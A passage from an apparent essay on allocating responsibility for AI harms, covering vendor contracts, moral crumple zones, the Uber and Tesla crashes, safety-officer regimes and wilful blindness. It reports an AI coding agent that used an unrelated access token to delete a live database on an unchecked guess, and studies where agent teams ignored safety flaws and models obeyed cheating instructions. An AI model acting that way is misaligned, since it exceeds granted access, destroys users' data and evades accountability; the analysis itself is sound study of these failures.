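Use restrictions can shift legal exposure to customers even if the vendor never enforces them. A vendor could forbid medical use without a doctor's review, never check which customers are hospitals, and collect their fees. If a patient sued, the vendor could then argue that the hospital had breached the contract. Vendors do sometimes enforce their restrictions. One participant told Widder and Nafus that his company had cancelled a contract over a customer's unethical use of its software, but that use had already been widely reported.

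Suppose the triage patient's loss is $500,000 and a court again assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. She collects the full amount from the hospital, which then tries to recover the other firms' shares. The integrator's contract caps everything it owes the hospital at $60,000, so the hospital recovers only $60,000 of the integrator's $250,000 share. The hospital also recovers the developer's $100,000 share, but the integrator has indemnified the developer and has to reimburse it.

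| Party | Share by fault | Pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100,000 | $0 |
| Integrator | $250,000 | $160,000 |
| Hospital | $150,000 | $340,000 |

The hospital pays more than twice its share and the developer pays nothing. This assumes that the courts enforce every term and that the integrator can afford to keep its promise. Some laws and bills would void such terms. The patient signed none of these contracts, so the cap and the disclaimer don't limit what she can claim, but they do affect which firm bears the cost if she wins.

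Vendors sometimes indemnify their customers instead. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* reproduces Anthropic's announcement that from January 2024 it would defend business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services, and pay any approved settlements or judgments. According to ConductAtlas, under the later terms Anthropic and its customers indemnify each other for intellectual-property claims. It makes sense for the developer to take on the copyright risk, because it chose the training data, which its customers can't inspect. But a copyright indemnity doesn't protect a hospital against an injury claim.

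Contracts can also misdescribe who is in control. Under European data protection law, a "controller" is mainly responsible for personal data, while a "processor" only follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers usually call themselves processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers. The EU's Court of Justice gives more weight to the facts than to the contract, but somebody has to bring a case or open an investigation first.

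### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that sells booking software to car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway stored the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives one account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

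The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data, along with the backups stored on the same volume. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab.

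Four companies were involved, and each could have prevented the loss or made it less likely.

**Railway, the cloud provider,** held deletions made in its dashboard for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deleted data at once when the request came through its API, the interface that programs use. The token gave access to the whole account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains. Crane says that every token was effectively all-powerful and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Most of these limit which projects a token can reach but not what it can do there, so a token for the live project could presumably still have deleted the live data.

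**Cursor**, which makes the coding tool, could have made the agent stop and ask before a destructive command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" for this purpose, and PocketOS had added its own written safety rules. But a model may not follow written rules, and a software step that requires a person's approval is harder to get around. Cursor probably couldn't have known how much access this token gave.

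**Anthropic, the model developer.** The model acted on a guess it should have checked. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact explanation of its behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, though Crane calls this one a confession. Crane deferred the question of Anthropic's responsibility and, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes, put more weight on the surrounding systems. Anthropic had no control over Railway's API and presumably knew nothing about PocketOS's database.

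**PocketOS**, the customer, kept the token in a file that the agent could read, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane fairly objects that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. That is a weaker excuse for the lack of an outside backup because, as Crane acknowledges, Railway stated in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By those criteria, Railway seems to deserve the largest share. Its dashboard already had the right safeguard, a 48-hour delay, which Railway extended to the API within days of the deletion. PocketOS also deserves some responsibility for the missing backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) instead attributes the harm to the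 agent's "autonomous decision", although the agent is the only participant that can't pay compensation.

Legal exposure follows the contracts. The rental businesses were customers of PocketOS, so a claim for their lost bookings would normally start there. PocketOS would then have to claim against Railway or Cursor, subject to any disclaimers and caps it had accepted. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so negligence law probably wouldn't help much. Contract terms therefore matter more to PocketOS than to an injured patient. Crane contacted lawyers, but spent the day after the deletion helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and that time was lost even though the data was later recovered.

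### When specialisation and contracts make a product safer

Firms have reasons to divide up the work besides escaping liability. Cen and colleagues point out that specialisation lets each organisation develop practices suited to its part of the work. A hospital couldn't train a large language model, and an integrator that serves fifty hospitals can learn from far more errors than any one of them could. According to research that Widder and Nafus review, modular software may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix, although too many small modules can cause errors where they connect. Central control also lets one fix protect all of a supplier's customers at once, as happened when Railway changed its API.

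An economist might also doubt that contracts leave the risk with the weakest bargainer. A powerful vendor can charge a higher price instead of insisting on wasteful terms. Suppose a safeguard would cost the integrator $10,000 and spare the hospital $30,000 in expected claims. If the integrator installs it, accepts liability for any remaining errors of that kind and raises its price by $20,000, both firms are up to $10,000 better off. By this reasoning, even a monopolist has a motive to offer the safer deal.

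The argument works only if the hospital knows about the $30,000. A hospital that hasn't seen the test results won't pay extra for protection against errors it doesn't know about, so a vendor that includes the protection will lose sales to a cheaper rival. The copyright indemnities probably came about because customers had read about the lawsuits and could ask who would pay, but missed heart attacks in women without chest pain get less publicity.

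Contracts are more likely to improve safety when they also require firms to share information. The integrator could require the developer to give notice before updating the model, and the hospital could require test results for different groups of patients. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask suppliers for model cards, documents that describe a model's tests and limitations, and back them up with contractual obligations. Buyers of physical goods already question their suppliers in this way. In the example from Hopkins and colleagues, notice of the transcription update would have let the sepsis company retest its own product.

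A large hospital group may be able to get such terms, but a small clinic probably can't. Even two well-informed firms have little reason to bargain over losses that neither expects to pay for. If the $30,000 were harm to patients who could not prove a claim, the safeguard would cost the integrator $10,000 and save the hospital nothing, so the two firms could agree to leave it out.

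## How responsibility spreads inside a firm, and what naming one person changes

A contract binds a firm as a whole, but people inside the firm decide who tests the product, who approves its release and who has to catch its mistakes. Those decisions also affect who takes the blame after an accident, which is often the person who was closest to it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

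One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and was already replacing them, though nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, so they had little practice flying by hand.

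Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed. Elish therefore thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because a company picks a scapegoat after the accident, while the design of these systems largely determines beforehand who will be at fault.

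Operators don't always get the blame when an automated system causes harm. When the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses of radiation, newspapers blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. The technician couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the accidents became public. The nurse in the triage case is more likely to be blamed than that technician. She can see both the patient and the proposed triage level, so it will look as if she could have corrected the level.

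Elish writes about public blame and leaves legal liability aside. The concept also can't establish whether a particular operator deserved the blame, because that requires knowing how much control the operator had.

### One driver charged in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's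 engineers had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, which left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to respond. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. According to Newsday (2023), Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone, while the television show that prosecutors said she was watching played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

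Even if the prosecutors were right about the phone, Uber's managers had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. The division had over 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations did that job as well.

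In March 2019 the prosecutor Polk (2019) wrote, in a one-page letter that gave no reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

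Both were right, which makes Vasquez an awkward example of a moral crumple zone. She had a real duty and could probably have saved Herzberg's life, so she deserved some blame. But the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019), and prosecutors charged nobody for the earlier actions and decisions. Only managers could have restored the second operator or the Volvo's automatic braking. After the crash they did both, and also had the software changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and didn't hit Herzberg.

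On the civil side, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reports. A family seeking compensation has little reason to pursue a test driver when it can pursue her employer, so the person held criminally responsible may not be the one who pays it.

### A third of the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

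In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes its 33% share, roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

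According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to the compensation, which would make the total about $86 million.

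The foundation has a fair point about how the case was tried. The claims against Tesla rested on strict liability, which doesn't require fault, whereas punitive damages require outrageous misconduct, and the jury made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was. But the foundation also argues that punitive damages should be unavailable whenever a third party bears primary responsibility for the injury. When a product relies on a driver to supervise it, most crashes will involve a driver who should have been watching. The rule would therefore make the moral crumple zone a legal defence, though only against punitive damages, because a manufacturer could design a product around an inattentive human and then cite that inattention to avoid punishment.

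McGee doesn't fit Elish's definition very well either. He had a brake pedal, and he admitted that he was speeding and looking for his phone. The jury gave him most of the fault, but because it had heard how Tesla marketed Autopilot, it could also give Tesla a share. Some of the crash data nearly didn't reach the jury. According to Electrek, Tesla denied that the data existed, an outside researcher later recovered it, and the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. When a company holds the only record of what its system did, everyone else may see only what the driver did.

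### People behave worse when someone else decides

Vasquez could have ended up taking the blame without Uber's managers planning it. Several experiments suggest that people act more selfishly when they can hand a decision to someone else or share it with a group, and that other people don't hold them responsible for it.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber gave participants $10 that they could share with a stranger. Some participants decided how much to share themselves. Others hired agents to decide for them over repeated rounds, and agents earned more when more participants hired them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants didn't have to tell agents to be selfish, because they could rehire the ones who gave little away. A manager could likewise encourage quick approvals without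 asking for them, by giving the next project to whichever tester approved the last one fastest.

Bartling and Fischbacher, in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), put people in groups of four to examine who gets punished for an unfair choice. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to take points from anyone in the group. If the first player made the unfair choice himself, he bore most of the punishment. If he delegated and the second player made the unfair choice, the punishment fell mainly on the second player, although the first gained just as much and could have chosen the fair split himself. More than half of first players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than one in five when it wasn't.

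Sharing a decision has a similar effect. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money in return for having a laboratory mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share took the money in the groups. Each member could reason that somebody else would probably take it anyway. If each of the other seven has a 50% chance of taking the money, one member's refusal saves the mice only once in 128 times (0.5⁷). Participants' beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the effect. Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", but the people who use it seem to be swayed by it.

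Delegating to a machine may be easier still. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. When instructed to cheat fully, human agents obeyed in roughly 25% to 40% of cases and language models in 58% to 98%, depending on the model and the task. The models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones may behave differently, but the finding about what people ask for doesn't depend on the model.

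None of these participants worked for a firm. They were mostly strangers playing for small sums, with no careers to protect. Colleagues who meet every day might watch each other more closely. In most of the games, everyone also knew what each choice would do, whereas a salesperson and a tester may each know only part of the danger. Vicarious liability can also reduce what a boss gains by delegating, because it makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong.

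Unlike interviews, the experiments can show cause, because researchers randomly assigned people to decide alone, delegate or share the decision. The arrangement itself therefore changed their behaviour. The AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed made the same kinds of excuses, which suggests that the effect exists in real companies, though its size there is unknown.

### Nine AI agents and a sepsis classifier

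Companies now also divide work among AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that responsibility can get lost among these agents too. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. All ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They learned from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the software on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and any missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment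 for only 14 people and so misses at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

Teams of agents accepted more deaths than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But the gap wasn't always larger for more capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

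To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. They tended to finish their own module and ignore problems in other parts of the system, explain them away or pass them on. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap in this task, though not proof, since the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. In the news task, the same analysis worked consistently for only one of the five models.

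They then tried to close the gap in the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is told that they are personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the project manager | No reliable improvement |
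| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | Usually closes the gap, with uneven results for two models |
| A safety lead and a safety specification | Reliably closes the gap |

Telling every agent it was responsible didn't reliably help, but telling just one did, as long as that agent could also change the others' work. In a separate set of tasks, agents wrote business proposals for clients whose requests were sometimes unethical. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect there with the one model that showed a clear gap.

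The comparison treats a single agent's choice as the right one, and someone who cared more about the hospital's budget might disagree. Human teams also may not work the same way. The study is still unusually relevant to human firms because nobody could fine, dismiss or prosecute the safety lead. Having the job and the power to do it was enough to improve the result without fear of those penalties. But a company that appoints an AI agent as safety lead still needs a person who is accountable for it.

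### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The European Union has written a version of this idea into its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of the code covers companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets Commitment 8 and gives companies a checklist. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a company to define four responsibilities and assign each of them. The code suggests who might hold them:

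| Responsibility | The job | A suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners manage the risks, and check that they do | An executive who doesn't run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
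| Assurance | Tell the board whether all this is adequate | Internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones |

The people who make the product own its safety because they can change the product. If safety belonged only to a safety department, the head of research could treat it as somebody else's problem. Someone else monitors safety because people who want to launch a product are poor judges of whether it is ready. At Uber, the head of operations had to run the testing programme and also judge whether it was too dangerous.

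The developer's safety framework, which sets out how it manages these risks, must describe who holds each responsibility. Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give those people staff, money, computing power and access to information. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture", so that those people take a balanced approach to risk.

Commitment 8 would deal with some of the failures in Tempe, but it lets a committee hold the oversight role, which again spreads responsibility across several people at the top of the company. The code sets no penalties for individuals. It also covers only developers of the most capable models, so neither the hospital nor the integrator that sells the triage product has to name anyone under it.

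### The Senior Managers Regime in British banks

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

Anyone who takes a senior role at a bank needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of what they are responsible for. The bank must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are visible. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The original legislation would have required managers to prove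 that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

A failed migration at TSB shows how the regime deals with suppliers. In April 2018 the bank moved about 5 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The main supplier was Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier properly, including checking whether Sabis was ready. Abarca couldn't defend himself by blaming Sabis, because supervising it was part of his job.

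If hospitals had a similar regime, one executive at each would need to be able to show that they had asked the integrator for its test results on women without chest pain. An integrator that wanted to sell to hospitals would then have to expect to be asked for them. Naming one person in each firm can therefore give each firm a reason to find out what its suppliers know.

The regime's effect on bank safety is harder to establish. About 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's own 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to speak well of their regulator's rules when it surveys them. There is also no good comparison group, because the regime took effect for all British banks at once, when they also faced new rules on capital, bonuses and the separation of retail banking. Regulators have penalised few senior managers, which could mean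 that managers became more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

The regime also burdens firms, which have to document responsibilities, get approvals and keep records in case they need to defend a decision. In 2025 the Treasury proposed halving that burden. British regulators had earlier asked whether banks should have a designated senior manager for AI, and most respondents thought the existing arrangements were enough. They may be right about banks, where one person already answers for technology and another for lending, but most integrators have no comparable arrangement.

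Several pieces of evidence support naming people, though each is weak. Bankers say it changes behaviour, and it works on teams of AI agents. It also removes the appeal that sharing and delegating had in the experiments, because a manager who stays answerable after delegating can't shift the blame.

### A named person without power

A named person may be no more than a moral crumple zone. A company could choose someone expendable, give them an impressive title and no budget, and dismiss them after the first disaster. Regulators and the public might accept this, particularly since participants in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment were so willing to punish the person who acted and spare the one who delegated. Abarca was the only TSB executive whom regulators fined, although the whole board had approved the migration. Naming one person can also make colleagues less careful, because they now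 see safety as that person's responsibility.

Vasquez's case supports the objection. Uber had in effect named her as the person who would prevent a crash, but she could only watch the road and take the wheel. She had no say over whether a second person sat beside her or whether the Volvo's automatic braking stayed on. By contrast, the safety lead in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues could open and change any part of the system.

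A named person's liability should therefore be no wider than their power. To be held liable for the triage product, the integrator's safety officer would need the power to stop or delay a release, and to withdraw the product from hospitals if it proved dangerous. The officer would also need to see every test result and complaint, including any the sales team might want to withhold, and have a contractual right to get information from the developer. The staff, money and computing power in Measure 8.2 matter because an officer who can block a release but has no testers must rely on the people whose work they are supposed to judge.

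The officer also needs protection from the rest of the company. If the chief executive can fire the officer for delaying a launch, or if the officer's bonus depends on sales, the veto has little practical effect. The officer could instead report directly to the board, which would have to approve any dismissal. The chief executive might still be allowed to overrule the officer, but only in writing, and whoever overrules the officer should take over responsibility for the result. That would make it much harder to blame the officer later and spare the officer from having to resign in protest.

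A safety officer who is punished for every patient the product harms, and gets no credit for those it helps, will fear blame too much and block useful products. The British test of reasonable steps reduces this problem because it depends on what the manager did, not on the outcome. A safety officer who tested the triage product properly, fixed what the tests found and told hospitals about its remaining weaknesses should be safe from punishment even if the product later misses a heart attack.

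Naming an officer also shouldn't replace the company's own liability. Abarca's £81,620 fine was about 0.17% of what TSB paid, and no individual at the integrator could cover many claims like the triage patient's $500,000. Keeping the company fully liable also gives it a reason to choose someone competent and listen to them, rather than name an expendable employee to bear the liability in its place.

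After an accident, a named officer with all these powers could still say that nobody had told them about the missed heart attacks. Under a reasonable-steps test, that excuse works only if the officer had made a serious effort to find out.

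## Wilful blindness and what a company can be said to know

A safety officer who never asked about missed heart attacks may just have been careless, but one who told the testers to keep their results to themselves probably expected bad news. Courts call such deliberate ignorance *wilful blindness* and often treat it as knowledge.

A patient who can prove negligence doesn't need the doctrine of wilful blindness, because a company can be negligent without anyone in it knowing of the danger. Knowledge matters when prosecutors charge a crime that requires it, when a victim asks for punitive damages, or when a statute puts duties on a company that knows of a defect.

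### A hidden compartment and a copied deep fryer

The classic American decision is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A stranger in Tijuana offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know the drugs were there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what it held. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he didn't know about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

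The appeals court upheld the conviction. The majority thought that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things without being certain of them. They also expected drug couriers to exploit a rule that excused deliberate ignorance.

Anthony Kennedy wrote for the four dissenting judges. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy thought the jury should have been told that Jewell needed the same awareness to be guilty, and that he was not guilty if he actually believed the car contained no drugs. Both conditions come from the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code.

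The leading case today is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A company, Pentalpha, bought a French firm's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it was sold without U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't say that the fryer was a copy, and the lawyer failed to find the French firm's patent. The Court could see no reason for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

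The Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. This is narrower than recklessness, which requires only that a person know of a substantial and unjustified risk. A negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test, which Pentalpha met by being deliberately indifferent to a known risk, because it required neither a high probability nor any active effort to stay ignorant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

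Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges shouldn't widen a statute because they find two states of mind equally bad. He also doubted that they always are, asking whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client will lie in court is as guilty as one who arranges the lie. He thought juries could often infer actual knowledge from the same evidence anyway. The majority in *Jewell* had already answered that many couriers can truthfully say they don't know what they are carrying, so if the law required actual knowledge, a jury could convict them only by getting the facts wrong.

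The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch takes a position between these in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He thinks the law may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only when the two are equally culpable, which depends largely on whether the person had a duty to find out and how badly they breached it. A defence lawyer may have a good reason not to ask a client certain questions, but it is hard to think of one for the head of a triage company not to ask whether the product misses heart attacks.

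### Four ways of not knowing about missed heart attacks

If the integrator never found out, at least on paper, how its product performs on women without chest pain, its legal position depends on how that happened.

| What the integrator did | What its managers believed | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought of testing for this | Nothing either way | Negligence |
| Postponed the test until after the launch | There might be a problem | Recklessness |
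| Cancelled the test | There was very probably a problem | Wilful blindness |
| Ran the test but forbade written results | They heard the results in a meeting | Actual knowledge |

The categories depend on the managers' reasons as well as their actions. A company that cancels a test because it has run out of money isn't wilfully blind, although launching without the test may be reckless. Postponing a test once is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance, but postponing it before three launches in a row, each time after an engineer has warned that the results will be bad, is much stronger evidence.

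Forbidding testers to write down their results is often worse than wilful blindness, because it hides the facts from a court while managers can still learn them. If the order also stops the testers from telling the chief executive, the chief executive may be wilfully blind even though the testers know. The chief executive's ignorance won't help the company, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job.

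Wilful blindness requires a belief that the fault is highly probable, so it doesn't cover many dangerous decisions. If managers think there is a 30% chance that the product misses far more heart attacks in women than nurses do, they are taking a serious risk with patients, but they don't believe the fault is highly probable. Lawyers can also argue about which fact counts, because it is almost certain that the product misses some heart attacks and much less certain that it misses an unacceptable number. Wilful blindness fits smuggling cases well because a compartment either contains drugs or doesn't, but recklessness is the more useful standard for most AI products.

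### When no single employee knows

In the earlier example, the tester knew the triage product's weakness and the salesperson knew where it would be used, but neither deliberately avoided finding out more. Whether the integrator knew it was selling a dangerous product to an emergency department depends on whether a court will combine what its employees knew.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the main authority for treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports until it received a subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and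 another a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that the instruction was necessary because companies routinely divide up knowledge.

To convict the bank, the jury also had to find that it had broken the law wilfully. The judge allowed the jury to find this either from one employee's state of mind or from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two former head tellers, so it found no individual guilty.

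Defence lawyers think people read too much into the case, but it probably supports a little more than Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) allow in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*. They point out that the appeals court, discussing the bank's intent, cited testimony that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". They conclude that the bank's guilt seemingly rested on her state of mind. But the court also said the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask about a customer they suspected of being a bookmaker.

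Later courts have mostly refused to go further. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against proving a company's guilty knowledge by piecing together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who may never have met. When prosecutors charged the Californian utility PG&E with wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules, they told the grand jury that it could consider all the employees' actions together. The judge let the charges stand, but told the trial jury that it needed to find a particular employee who had acted wilfully.

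The U.S. Justice Department has also become less willing to bring such cases. According to Nyquist and colleagues, two senior officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they have enough evidence to charge an individual. This is close to the rule that left nobody adequately responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster.

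Refusing to combine employees' innocent fragments of knowledge seems right for serious crimes. The tester and the salesperson made no decision to endanger anyone, and the integrator's poor communications amount to negligence, for which the patient can already sue. The case is harder when a company keeps the fragments separate on purpose. Nyquist and colleagues say courts are reluctant to let a company protect itself by intentionally dividing up what its employees know, and warn readers to avoid even appearing to do so.

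Dividing up work is also normal engineering practice, so it can be hard to tell whether a company meant to keep people ignorant. One useful sign would be whether the company shares good results more widely than bad ones. If the integrator's sales team receives every favourable test result and none of the unfavourable ones, the company can evidently pass on results.

Even the broadest version of collective knowledge combines only what people within one company know. No court adds what the developer knows about its model to what the hospital knows about its patients. Dividing knowledge between two firms could therefore carry less legal risk than dividing it between two departments. But Pentalpha hid its copying from an outside lawyer, and the Supreme Court counted that against it. An integrator that hired an independent auditor without mentioning that its product was for emergency departments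 would be in much the same position.

### The extended corporate mind

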